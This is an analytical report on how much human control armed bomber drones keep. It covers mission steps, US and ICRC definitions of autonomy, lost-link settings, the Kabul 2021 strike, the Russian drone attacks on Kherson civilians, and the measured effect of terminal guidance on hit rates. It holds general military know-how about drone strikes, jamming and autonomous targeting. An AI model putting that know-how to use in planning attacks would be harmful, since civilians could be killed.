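# Human control and mission effectiveness in armed autonomous bomber drones

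## Bomber drones and the decisions people can keep

A bomber drone is an uncrewed aircraft that releases a bomb and, if the mission goes to plan, flies home to carry another. A one-way drone is itself the munition and destroys itself by flying into its target. A pilot on the ground can fly either kind by hand, and software can take over anything from the steering to the choice of what to hit. Armed forces must therefore choose which decisions people keep. A person may approve every bomb, or may pick the target and let software finish the attack. One person may instead watch over several aircraft that attack on their own, and be able to stop them. Commanders may also set limits before launch, such as an area, a time and a description of permitted targets, and leave the rest to the machine.

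### The aircraft

The best-known bomber drones are large. A crew on the ground flies the MQ-9 Reaper, the US Air Force's main armed drone, usually over a satellite link. Each Reaper costs about $30 million, and the Air Force looked for something cheaper after losing "dozens" of them in Iran, as Udinmwen reported in *America's next combat drone could trade premium price tags* (2026).

Ukraine's heavy bombers are large multirotors, drones lifted by several propellers, and they fly mostly at night. The first were converted agricultural aircraft. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Launches New ‘Gauntlet’ Mission C Competition* puts their price at $10,000 to $30,000, against $400 to $1,000 for a small one-way drone, and reports Ukrainian operators' claim that a heavy bomber typically survives 30 to 70 sorties. At that rate, the aircraft costs about $140 to $1,000 per sortie, excluding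 bombs, batteries and crews. The bomber can therefore compete with the one-way drone on price, and it can attack more than once per flight. The same article cites experts who credit heavy bombers with 20 to 30% of Russian casualties and one-way drones with 40 to 50%. These shares are best treated as rough estimates because the article doesn't name the experts or describe their method.

In July 2026 the Pentagon asked industry for something similar. ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Opens $32M Solicitation for Reusable Bomber Drones* reports that the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, a $1.1 billion effort to field more than 200,000 American-made drones by 2027, had until then bought one-way drones and now presented the bombers as a complement to them. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon adds ‘bombers’ to Drone Dominance Program* (2026) describes a request for aircraft that soldiers could carry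 on their backs or in a light vehicle, with a mission range of 15 to 30 kilometres and room for more than one bomb. About $32 million would buy up to 1,200 prototypes. Automated target recognition was desirable but not required. Shephard Media's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond* reported that eight suppliers, six of them Ukrainian, competed in flight trials at Camp Grayling in Michigan on 13 November 2026.

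### Seven steps of a mission

Bombing missions involve the same tasks whatever the size of the aircraft: finding a possible target, identifying it, authorising the attack, flying the aircraft there, aiming, releasing the bomb, and assessing what it hit. The table shows who or what does each task under the four arrangements. A "target profile" is the description, set in advance, of what the software may treat as a target.

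| Step | A person approves every bomb | Software finishes the attack | One person supervises several bombers | Limits set before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Person, perhaps with software cues | Person, perhaps with software cues | Software | Software |
| Identify | Person | Person | Software; the person may check | Software, against a target profile |
| Authorise | Person, for each bomb | Person, by picking the target | Person, in advance, with a veto | Person, in advance only |
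| Fly | Person or autopilot | Person or autopilot, then software near the target | Software | Software |
| Aim | Person, perhaps with software help | Software | Software | Software |
| Release | Person | Software | Software, unless the person stops it | Software |
| Assess | Person | Person | Person, with software help | Person, from whatever record survives |

The "authorise" row matters most. Each column has a last human act, called activation, after which the system can attack without further approval. When a person approves every bomb, activation and release happen at practically the same moment. When software finishes the attack, activation happens when a person picks the target, perhaps a minute before release. Under limits set before launch, activation may be the launch itself, with the whole outward flight still to come. The longer the gap between activation and release, the more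 the scene can change without anyone having to look at it again. A truck may drive off, or a family may walk into the yard.

In the third column, the aircraft select targets themselves and the supervisor can only intervene. Who selects the targets is a separate matter from how many aircraft a person handles, so a person who runs six bombers and approves each bomb belongs in the first column, however busy the job becomes.

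### What sets bombing apart from one-way attack

A bomber drone can return with its bomb still aboard, so an operator who decides not to strike loses only a flight. The same decision with a one-way drone often means losing the drone, since many cannot land safely once armed or lack the battery to return. An approving officer who is in doubt therefore has less to lose by waiting, asking, or giving up the strike when the aircraft is a bomber. For the same reason, a bomber's default lost-link behaviour (what it does when it loses contact) can be to go home without releasing its bomb, an option that a one-way drone may not have.

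Human control is also easier to keep because bomber drones spend most of a mission travelling. At an assumed speed of 60 kilometres an hour, a drone needs 15 minutes to cover 15 kilometres and half an hour to cover 30, and then it must fly back. Identification, approval and release take up a small part of that time, and a person can judge the strike without watching the rest of the flight. A force short of trained people could let software fly the drone to and from the target area and assign people only to the few minutes in which it might drop a bomb.

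The few minutes that need a person come near the target, where an enemy has most reason to jam the radio link. The *Defense Primer* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, gives communications loss as the main reason anyone expects to want autonomous weapons. An ordinary bomb also cannot be called back once it is released, so a bomber's operator can hesitate without losing much, but only until then. The pilot of a one-way drone with a working video link can still swerve away in the last second.

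A bomber that returns brings back its recordings, so investigators may have more evidence than the last frames of a broken video feed. But it also flies its next sortie with the same software. A recognition fault that would cause one wrong strike in a one-way drone may recur through dozens of flights, unless somebody examines the recordings and grounds the fleet.

### In, on and out of the loop

People who debate such weapons usually sort them by whether a human is in, on or out of the "loop", the cycle of finding, deciding and attacking. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected or approved. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

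The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, does not use these labels. Officials were still reviewing the directive in late September 2026, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which relays the Washington Post. The directive's glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised system lets operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Congressional Research Service matches autonomous systems to "out of the loop", semi-autonomous systems to "in the loop" and supervised systems to "on the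 loop". This matching obscures the fact that the directive treats supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon, despite the operator's veto.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian guardian of the law of war, draws much the same line from a different starting point. In its 2021 position, the ICRC defines autonomous weapon systems as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". After a person activates or launches the weapon, its sensors detect something that fits a generalised target profile, and the match triggers the strike. The ICRC concludes that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

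Both definitions turn on who selects the target. Neither asks how clever the software is. The Congressional Research Service makes the point explicitly about the American categories, which rest on the operator's role "rather than in the technological sophistication of the weapon system". A current product shows how far the two can diverge. Neros Technologies, a Californian company, says that its one-way Archer AI drone can "fly itself to an operator-selected target", as Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026) reported. This is terminal guidance, software that steers the last part of an attack on a target a person has already picked. If the company's description is right, a person has chosen what dies, and the weapon is semi-autonomous however advanced its vision system may be. A land mine has no software worth the name, yet the ICRC has called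 mines rudimentary autonomous weapons, because the victim's step sets them off and nobody picks the victim. (The American directive simply exempts mines.)

The choice of target is a good place to draw the line because the law of war and ordinary moral blame both depend on whether the target was a soldier or a farmer, and on who made that judgment. A line based on technical sophistication would also move with every software update. The test still leaves a great deal to the machine. The Department of Defense lets a semi-autonomous weapon find and identify possible targets, draw the operator's attention to them, rank the ones selected, steer itself in and time the shot. A bomber's software may therefore decide the moment of release while a human remains officially in the loop.

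The directive excludes unguided munitions but covers armed platforms, including remotely operated ones. The natural reading is that the exclusion applies to an unguided bomb but not to an aircraft whose software determines where to drop it.

The categories are less clear-cut than their definitions suggest. A "specific target group" is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general class or a model of tank. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, considers a brigade that sends a swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan finds no answer in the directive to whether the swarm may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the group, but thinks this would arguably break the chain of human judgment. Bombers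 with a long flight to the target face this problem.

An aircraft's label can also change. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* criticizes the American definitions because many existing weapons satisfy several of them, depending on the mode in which they operate. A bomber might wait for approval on one sortie and attack within preset limits on the next, with only a setting changed. It therefore makes more sense to classify each mission than the aircraft.

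The most serious worry about the selection test is that a person can select in name only. Suppose the software marks a vehicle and the operator, on the fortieth such prompt of the night, presses "yes" within a second. Formally, a human chose the target, but the operator may have approved it out of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Asking who selects is the right way to sort weapons, but it does not show whether anyone exercised judgment.

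### Effectiveness, reliability and accountability

Effectiveness is the share of missions that achieve what the commander wanted, weighed against the aircraft, money and time they use up. The Pentagon's competition measures part of this. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, judges combine results such as mission time and accuracy with the operators' own evaluations, and also score supply chains and production capacity. The request specifies at least 30 missions before loss, and preferably 150. If the chance of loss on each mission is a constant *p*, an aircraft flies an average of 1/*p* missions, including the one on which it is lost. An average of 30 missions therefore corresponds to losing about 3.3% of aircraft per flight, and 150 to about 0.7%. The Ukrainian operators' 30 to 70 sorties would correspond to loss rates of 3.3% to 1.4%. These figures measure survival, not whether the bombs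 hit the right things.

Reliability is how consistently the people and the machine together do what the commander intended, above all how rarely they strike the wrong thing. The Department of Defense uses the term "unintended engagement" for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. The natural measure is the number of unintended engagements per hundred weapon releases. The denominator matters because two wrong strikes in 100 releases make a rate of 2%, but if those releases took 200 missions, the rate per mission is only 1%. Valid targets that the system missed need a separate count. So do false alarms, in which the software marks something as a target when it is not one, even if a person catches the error in time.

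The two measures conflict, because a bomber that never releases its weapons would avoid hitting a school but would also fail its mission. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", which rules out never attacking. The directive also counts human error, jamming and enemy decoys among the causes of failure, so a laboratory score for the recognition software alone does not measure reliability in this sense. Someone has to keep counting failures after the weapon enters service, which is not guaranteed. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, and three of the ten did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed,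 report shows* (2026). Not all ten projects were weapons, and some were at an early stage.

Accountability is harder to measure. It means that after a wrongful strike an investigator can identify the people who made the decisive choices, establish what they knew, and hold them responsible. Two rival standards describe what those people should contribute. Many states and campaigners want "meaningful human control", under which people understand, direct and answer for each use of force. The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", calls for human decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon but does not require manual control. Tan notes that neither phrase has an agreed definition, and an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argues that "meaningful" is too vague and contentious and proposes "mindful" instead.

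Investigators can learn more from the record of each weapon release than from a new adjective for human control. They can check whether the record shows who activated the weapon, what that person could see at the time, how many seconds they had, and whether they could still have stopped the attack. The share of releases with all four details on record is a crude measure of accountability, but investigators can compute it. Even with complete records, courts and commanders would still have to decide whether the person named had a real choice.

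## A person approves every bomb

In the strictest of the four arrangements, the drone drops a bomb only when a person watching through its camera orders it to. The operator therefore needs a picture clear enough to base the decision on, enough time to decide, and a working link that carries video from the drone and commands back to it.

### From take-off to release

Crews in Nemesis, a Ukrainian heavy-bomber unit, program a drone's route in advance and take manual control only near the target, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on the Ukrainian arms industry. A Starlink satellite terminal on the drone carries the video and commands. The unit says one of its operators works from an office in Kyiv and drops three or four munitions per mission.

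The crew has several chances to call off an attack. It can refuse the target before take-off or turn the aircraft round on the way out. Over the target area, the operator compares the scene with the briefing, checking whether this is the right vehicle, who is near it, and whether anything has changed since somebody last looked. An officer watching the same video may also have to agree. The operator then aims and gives the release command, after which nobody can stop the bomb.

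If an aircraft carries three or four bombs, the operator has to approve each one separately, because the scene changes after the first explosion as people run out of buildings or come to help the wounded. If an officer approves a target once and the pilot then drops every bomb on it, the officer has really judged only the first.

Researchers at the London School of Economics (LSE, 2026) cite an estimate that a pilot's skill, experience and adaptability determine up to 80% of a mission's success. That figure is an upper limit, but reports from the front also suggest that the pilot matters a great deal. A Ukrainian officer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* said that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot. Good pilots are also scarce. Ukraine is short of soldiers,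 and the same article reports that Rubicon, a Russian drone centre, has made killing Ukrainian drone operators a priority.

### How the link fails and what that costs

Jamming drowns the radio signal in noise. Distance weakens the signal even without jamming, and hills or buildings can block it. A Russian counter-drone unit named distance and terrain as obstacles for Ukrainian drones around Bakhmut, according to EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones 'Fall Prey' To Russian EW Attacks*. The headline's 90% figure is an old claim by the people doing the jamming and deserves little weight. A relay in the air can extend the signal's range. CEPA's *Putin Exposed by Ukraine's Wicked Witches* quotes a Russian blogger as saying that Ukraine's heavy bombers also relay signals for smaller strike drones. If he is right, losing one bomber may cut other pilots off from their aircraft.

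A satellite link largely solves the problem of distance, but the mission then depends on whoever runs the satellites. On 1 February 2026, SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from its Starlink network. The Institute for the Study of War judged in *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* that the block was already weakening Russian attacks on Ukrainian supply lines at longer ranges, but was unlikely to stop attacks closer to the front.

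Radio jamming cannot block commands sent through a fibre-optic cable that the drone unreels behind it. Russia began fielding drones with these cables in 2024, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*. In the article, Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, says the cable proved "far more effective than AI-based targeting". His comparison concerns small one-way drones. A cable is harder to use on a bomber, because it must also stay intact on the return flight, or the bomber has to fly back without its pilot's control.

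The most recent overall figures come from September 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Are Expensive Droned Numbered?* (2026) reports that forces in the Ukraine war launch 16,000 to 17,000 small drones every day, and that 80 to 90% of them never complete their missions, which leaves between 1,600 and 3,400 successes a day. The article doesn't separate losses to jamming from those caused by gunfire, technical faults or anything else that stops a drone. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, told Euromaidan Press in 2025 that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling.

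These failure rates don't necessarily contradict the Ukrainian crews who claim 30 to 70 sorties for a heavy bomber, because a bomber that turns back with its bomb has failed its mission but hasn't been lost. The failure rates also cover many kinds of small drone, not just bombers.

For a bomber, losing the aircraft costs far more than losing the mission. A $20,000 aircraft that survives 30 sorties on average costs about $670 per sortie in aircraft losses. If jamming interrupts 40% of flights before anyone has approved a bomb, and every interrupted aircraft gets home, those losses come to about $1,100 per completed mission. If half of the interrupted aircraft crash instead, losses rise from 3.3% to about 23% of sorties, and the cost per completed mission rises to about $7,800. The 40% and the half are invented for illustration, but they show why a crew cares so much about what the aircraft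 does by itself when it loses contact. The other side will also use some of the crashed aircraft. CEPA quotes a Russian soldier who says that his comrades use captured Ukrainian heavy drones to carry food, ammunition and fuel.

Large drones have been lost too. Small Wars Journal cites a Washington Post count of at least 45 Reapers lost in operations against Iran by mid-August 2026. The article attributes such losses mainly to air defences, which would have brought the aircraft down however good the link was.

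### What the drone does when contact ends

Before each flight somebody must settle the lost-link behaviour. The table compares four options.

| Lost-link behaviour | What the drone does | What remains of human control | Main cost or danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies home with its bomb | All of it, since nothing falls without approval | The mission fails, and the aircraft may get lost if the enemy also jams satellite navigation |
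| Hold | Waits for contact to resume | All of it, and the operator may get the decision back | The wait drains the battery and exposes the aircraft |
| Continue to the approved target | Finishes an attack that a person approved before contact ended | A person chose the target but can no longer call off the attack | The scene may have changed since the approval |
| Search for another target | Attacks whatever fits its target profile | People set the limits, but nobody chooses the target | The drone may attack civilians or its own side's troops |

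If the drone returns or holds when the link fails, a person still approves every bomb. Continuing to the approved target weakens that rule, because the operator activates the attack before the link fails and possibly minutes before release. Some developers still count this as human control. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes software that Fire Point, a Ukrainian maker of long-range drones, is developing to recognise a target and make the final approach during a long loss of contact. The company calls its approach "human-in-the-loop" because a person still has to take part. By the usual definition, the label is accurate if that person chose the specific target.

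The description "a person approves every bomb" no longer fits a drone that goes looking for another target. An expert interviewed by UNN says an operator guides the drone to an area, where it can search for and identify targets alone if contact fails. Losing contact therefore changes the drone from a human-in-the-loop system to a human-out-of-the-loop one. The expert warns that an error on a 200-kilometre flight could make such a drone a threat to civilians or friendly forces.

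A force may therefore sincerely assure the public that its operators approve every bomb, while a lost-link setting that hardly anyone looks at makes an exception for jamming. Jamming is normal near the front. As it gets stronger, more missions fail under "return" and "hold", and the other two settings become more tempting. Much of the appeal of terminal guidance comes from this pressure. Anyone checking a claim of human control should ask for the lost-link setting first.

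### Kabul, 29 August 2021

The best-documented failure of human approval did not involve jamming. In the last days of the American evacuation from Kabul, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghan civilians. Three days later, a US strike cell in Qatar was looking for people who might attack the airport. Intelligence indicated that ISIS-K planners were using a particular compound and that a white car would play an important part in another attack.

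According to the U.S. Department of Defense's account of the day, as many as six MQ-9 Reapers and other surveillance aircraft watched the compound. In the morning, observers saw a white car arrive there and followed it around the city for about eight hours while its occupants moved supplies in and out. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that the observers mistook him for a terrorist handling explosives when he loaded water cans into his Toyota Corolla. Late in the afternoon, he pulled into a compound about three kilometres from the airport, where a man walked up to the car. The observers judged this man to be a co-conspirator.

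They fired while the car was standing still because they believed this would reduce the danger to civilians. The Hellfire missile was set to explode inside the car for the same reason. It hit at 4:53 p.m. and killed ten civilians. The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC) lists them as Ahmadi; three of his children, Zamir (20), Faisal (16) and Farzad (10); his cousin Naser (30); and five more children, Arwin, Benyamin, Hayat, Malika and Somaya, aged two to seven.

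That day U.S. Central Command (2021) said it was "confident we successfully hit the target" and cited secondary explosions as evidence that the car had carried explosives. In September its commander, General Kenneth McKenzie, called the strike a tragic mistake and took full responsibility.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then led a second review, for which his team interviewed 29 people. He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. The forces had never found the Corolla that the intelligence described, CBS News reports, and they interpreted Ahmadi's errands as part of a plot that he had nothing to do with. Nobody noticed a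 child in the compound who was visible on video two minutes before the launch. Said found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence. He described an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). His recommendations included a "red team" to argue against the prevailing interpretation.

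The weapon was a missile, but a person had to approve the strike, as with a bomb. The communications link held, and the observers had more aircraft and far more time than a bomber crew near the front can expect. Said still defended them by citing a lack of time. Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* quotes him as saying that he had weeks with the data while they had hours. Yet eight hours of watching seems to have made the observers more confident in their mistake. One person with the standing to disagree might have saved lives, even if longer observation would not have.

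Said also warned against drawing lessons about the whole drone programme from a "very unique" strike. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* objects that his findings are too narrow and that the fault may lie in how the United States identifies targets. An earlier strike, carried out without the pressure of the Kabul evacuation, supports the objection. According to declassified documents cited by Airwars, which monitors civilian harm from military action, a vehicle's speed was the reason for a strike on 11 May 2017, during the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The strike killed two civilians, whom officials quickly recognised as children when they reviewed the footage afterwards.

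### Kherson

Unlike the operators in Kabul, who thought they were killing a terrorist, Russian drone operators across the Dnipro River from the Ukrainian city of Kherson could see that they were attacking civilians. *They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, documents their campaign, which began in July 2024. Most of the aircraft were bomber drones, commercial models that Russian forces had modified to drop explosives and fly back for reuse. The operators occasionally used one-way drones as well. A remote pilot watched live video, chose the target and released the explosive.

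The Commission, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, interviewed 91 people from the affected areas and examined more than 300 videos, 124 of which it could place on a map. The victims had been walking, cycling, waiting for buses or riding in ambulances. In September 2024, a drone followed a 23-year-old woman who was cycling towards the city centre and dropped an explosive that injured her leg. A Russian Telegram channel later posted the video with a boastful caption about the attack's precision. Most attacks took place in daylight. The Commission found no soldiers or military equipment at the scene in the incidents it investigated, and it concluded that the operators knew whom they were attacking. By then the attacks had killed almost 150 people. The Commission classed the individual attacks as war crimes and the killings as the crime against humanity of murder.

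That October, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) extended these findings to attacks along more than 300 kilometres of the front, where local authorities had counted over 200 civilians killed and over 2,000 injured since July 2024. It concluded that the attacks were part of a coordinated policy to drive people from their homes, and so amounted to the crime against humanity of forcible transfer. The Commission could not finish investigating Russian allegations of Ukrainian drone attacks on civilians because it had no access to the occupied areas and Russia did not answer its questions. Its findings therefore don't allow a comparison of how the two armies behave.

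Short-range drones have continued to kill people in Kherson region. Ukrainian prosecutors put the death toll at 287 in the part of the region that Ukraine has retaken, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Invaders increasingly use short-range drones against civilians, 127 killed in Kherson alone*, published in 2026. UA.News' *In Komyshany, in the Kherson region, a Russian drone killed a local* reports, citing the regional prosecutor's office, that an explosive dropped by a drone killed a 59-year-old man in Komyshany, near Kherson city, on 26 November 2026.

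Kherson is a harder case than Kabul for anyone who relies on human approval to protect civilians. A red team or a sharper camera might have prevented the Kabul strike. In Kherson, the cameras were good enough and the operators had time to follow people down the street, so better equipment would only have made them more accurate. Human approval protects civilians only when both the operator and the army want to spare them. Software might not have spared anyone either, because the same commanders would have written its target profile.

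### The chance to abort and the decision on record

Defenders of human approval can accept all of this, because their argument requires only that a person who is watching can still stop an attack, even if people decide badly. In Kabul, the child was visible on the screen two minutes before the launch, and anyone who noticed could have stopped the attack by speaking up. If the last human decision had come twenty minutes earlier, nobody would have needed to be watching by then.

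It is hard to know how often operators call off a strike. Inquiries and newspapers mostly record strikes that nobody stopped, because a cancelled strike leaves no victims. The strikes in Kabul and Kherson show that human approval can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does. Armed forces could provide the missing data by publishing how many strikes their operators abort and why. Bomber drone crews are well placed to keep count, because the drone normally returns from an aborted mission with both its bomb and the video.

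The second part of the defence is that investigators can examine a human decision afterwards. Said's team compared the Kabul footage with the testimony of the people who had watched it live, and so established that they had missed the child. In Kherson the live video was evidence of what the operators knew, and the Commission went on to identify several drone units, their operators and their commanders. If software had chosen the cyclist, the same footage would not have shown that any person meant to attack her, which would have complicated a criminal case.

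The investigation is less certain to reach the public. The full Kabul report is classified. Adam Schiff, then chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said in a statement reported by CBS News that he was not convinced the published summary "provides for real accountability". Central Command had said on the day of the strike that it had "no indications" of civilian casualties. Documents that the New York Times later obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show that six of nine witnesses learned almost immediately that the strike might have killed civilians, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. The Commission got much of its Kherson evidence from videos published by channels linked to the attacking units. Investigators would have had far less evidence about a unit that kept its recordings private.

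## Software finishes the attack after a person picks the target

Many small drones fail in the last few hundred metres of an attack, where the jamming is often strongest and the target may be moving. With terminal guidance, software flies this part of the attack. In *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a demonstration. The pilot found a moving truck on the video and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and the software then tracked it and steered the drone towards it. While the link to the drone works, the pilot can watch the approach and, in at least one widely used system, make small corrections. If the link fails, the software keeps steering the drone towards whatever the pilot marked.

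The person still picks the target, but the software takes over the steering, the aim and, on a bomber, the moment of release. A pilot who flies by hand has to keep choosing to attack, because the attack ends if the pilot stops steering, but once the software is flying, the attack goes ahead unless somebody stops it. Military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that such software compares camera images with stored examples but does not "understand" a situation as an operator does. For example, it can keep a truck in view without detecting that a child has climbed into the back.

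Bondar writes that a drone that locks onto its target before it reaches the jamming can proceed "without a human in the loop". She means that nobody is flying it, since a person has still selected the target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that, according to its Russian developers, the Tyuvik attack drone likewise strikes by itself after an operator has determined the target.

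If the chosen truck drives behind a building, the drone may lose track of it. UNN's experts describe software that can find a lost target again. But if a similar truck comes out on the other side, the drone may attack a vehicle that nobody picked.

Most of the evidence on performance concerns one-way drones. The Fourth Law, the Ukrainian company behind the truck demonstration, was still testing a bomber version in the laboratory when Bondar wrote. The bomber's software would make the final approach and drop the bomb, and the pilot would then take back control and fly the aircraft home. The company expects a computer to time the drop more precisely than a person can, which is plausible but so far only the developer's expectation.

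### How much terminal guidance improves success

Bondar reports that terminal guidance raises the share of successful attacks from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, and that one or two drones can do work that used to take eight or nine. She interviewed dozens of people, including Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and several from different organisations agreed on the success rates. They were well placed to know, but the manufacturers were selling the technology, the officers wanted more of it, and Bondar used to advise the Ukrainian government on defence and innovation, as Nover notes in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. Her study doesn't include a count of flights or a list of targets, so readers can't recalculate the rates.

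Drone operators also have a loose standard of success. They told Bondar that they expect a hit within a "reasonable radius", meaning the drone will probably hit the tank or trench but may miss its weakest point. That accuracy may be enough against a tank in a field but is less reassuring when the tank is parked beside an occupied house.

If every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and attempts don't affect one another, the average number of attempts per success is 1/*p*. The average is 6.7 attempts at a 15% success rate and 1.3 at 75%. The table applies this formula to the rates Bondar collected.

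| Who or what flies the last stretch | Success rate | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, on most missions with small one-way drones | 10 to 15% | 6.7 to 10 |
| Highly skilled pilot | 30 to 50% | 2 to 3.3 |
| Terminal guidance | 70 to 80% | 1.3 to 1.4 |

The formula also gives the success rate from the number of drones used per target. Eight or nine drones per target imply a success rate of 11 to 13%, and one or two imply 50 to 100%. The saving in drones is therefore probably the same estimate in another form and shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence.

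Some targets will take many more attempts than the average. With a 15% chance of success per attempt, about one target in five would survive ten attempts. The average itself rises if some targets are harder to hit than others. Suppose half are easy, with a 25% chance of success per attempt, and half are well defended, with a 5% chance. The average chance is still 15%, but the easy targets take an average of four attempts each and the hard ones twenty, so the force needs an average of 12 attempts per target instead of 6.7. Terminal guidance might save more attempts than the simple formula suggests if it helps most against the defended targets, and fewer if crews use it mainly on the easy ones.

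The Fourth Law now makes a more modest claim. In September 2026 its representative Maksym Savanevskyi said that automatic target capture makes a radio-controlled drone two to four times more effective, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*. Starting from 15%, that would mean a success rate of 30 to 60%, or 3.3 to 1.7 attempts per success. Bondar's ranges imply a gain of 3.5 times (20% to 70%) to eight times (10% to 80%), although she summarises it as three to four times. The possible gain depends on the starting rate. A pilot who already succeeds 40% of the time can't become four times better, and reaching 75% would less than double their success rate. Beginners gain the most, and according to Bondar they can learn to use the automatic functions in half an hour to a day.

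The technology would be worth buying even at the lower claimed success rates. Bondar puts the price of The Fourth Law's module at $50 to $100. A $500 drone that succeeds 15% of the time costs about $3,300 per success. Adding a $100 module would cut that to $800 at a 75% success rate, or to $2,000 at 30%, the bottom of Savanevskyi's range.

These rates are compatible with the estimate in Small Wars Journal that 80 to 90% of small drones in the Ukraine war never complete their missions, if few drones carry the software. If guided drones succeed 75% of the time and the rest 15%, the overall rate stays at or below 20% as long as no more than one drone in twelve has guidance. By Bondar's count, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, compared with almost 2 million drones of all kinds. The share has grown since then, and if the overall success rate doesn't rise with it, the claim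 that guided drones succeed 70 to 80% of the time will become difficult to defend.

### The test of September 2026

The Ukrainian defence ministry and Brave1 have since run a test with fixed rules, described in Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*. Seven companies had up to three attempts each. Their drones had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. A company needed two hits to pass, and six of the seven passed.

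Censor.NET gives no overall hit rate, but the rules put limits on it. Each of the six successful companies hit the vehicle at least twice in three attempts, and the seventh hit it at most once. The combined rate was therefore between 57% (12 hits in 21 attempts) and about 90% (19 in 21). Bondar's 70 to 80% falls within that range, but so do lower rates.

This is better evidence than the interviews because every company faced the same task and the ministry, not the seller, decided who passed. The ministry isn't neutral, since it wants to buy the technology quickly, but it has little to gain from buying drones that miss. The test's main weakness is its small size, at most 21 flights against one kind of vehicle. Censor.NET doesn't mention jamming, which is a major reason for using the software. It also doesn't mention pilots flying the same course by hand, a comparison needed to measure how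 much the guidance helped. The published scenario includes no civilian vehicles that a drone could hit by mistake.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine also announced in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year. Total verified Ukrainian drone hits rose 2.4-fold, from about 105,800 in January to about 255,930 in September, according to the ministry's monthly figures in UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck more* (2026). If the two counts cover the same kinds of hit, the AI-guided share roughly quadrupled. This is good evidence of how fast the technology is spreading, but not that it is improving, because ten times as many guided drones with an unchanged success rate would also produce ten times as many hits.

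### Failed attempts and wrong strikes

At a success rate of 75%, a quarter of attempts fail. A failed attempt may be a drone that crashed in a field, a warhead that didn't explode, a near miss, a hit on a passing car, or a bomber that returned without releasing anything. Bondar's figures don't separate these outcomes, so they don't show what share of the bombs hit the wrong people.

To get 100 hits, an army needs about 667 attempts at the 15% hit rate of manual control, with 567 failures, but only about 133 attempts at the 75% rate of terminal guidance, with 33 failures. If 2% of the failures under manual control hit something they shouldn't (an invented figure), that makes about 11 wrong strikes. Guided drones would cause as many only if a third of their failures hit the wrong thing. By this reasoning, terminal guidance could protect civilians just by reducing the number of attempts.

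The conclusion changes if the army launches as many drones as before. With 667 guided drones, it would score 500 hits and fail 167 times. If one failure in ten struck the wrong thing, there would be 17 wrong strikes instead of 11, though also five times as many hits. An army short of soldiers and facing a larger enemy will probably use at least some of the gain to attack more.

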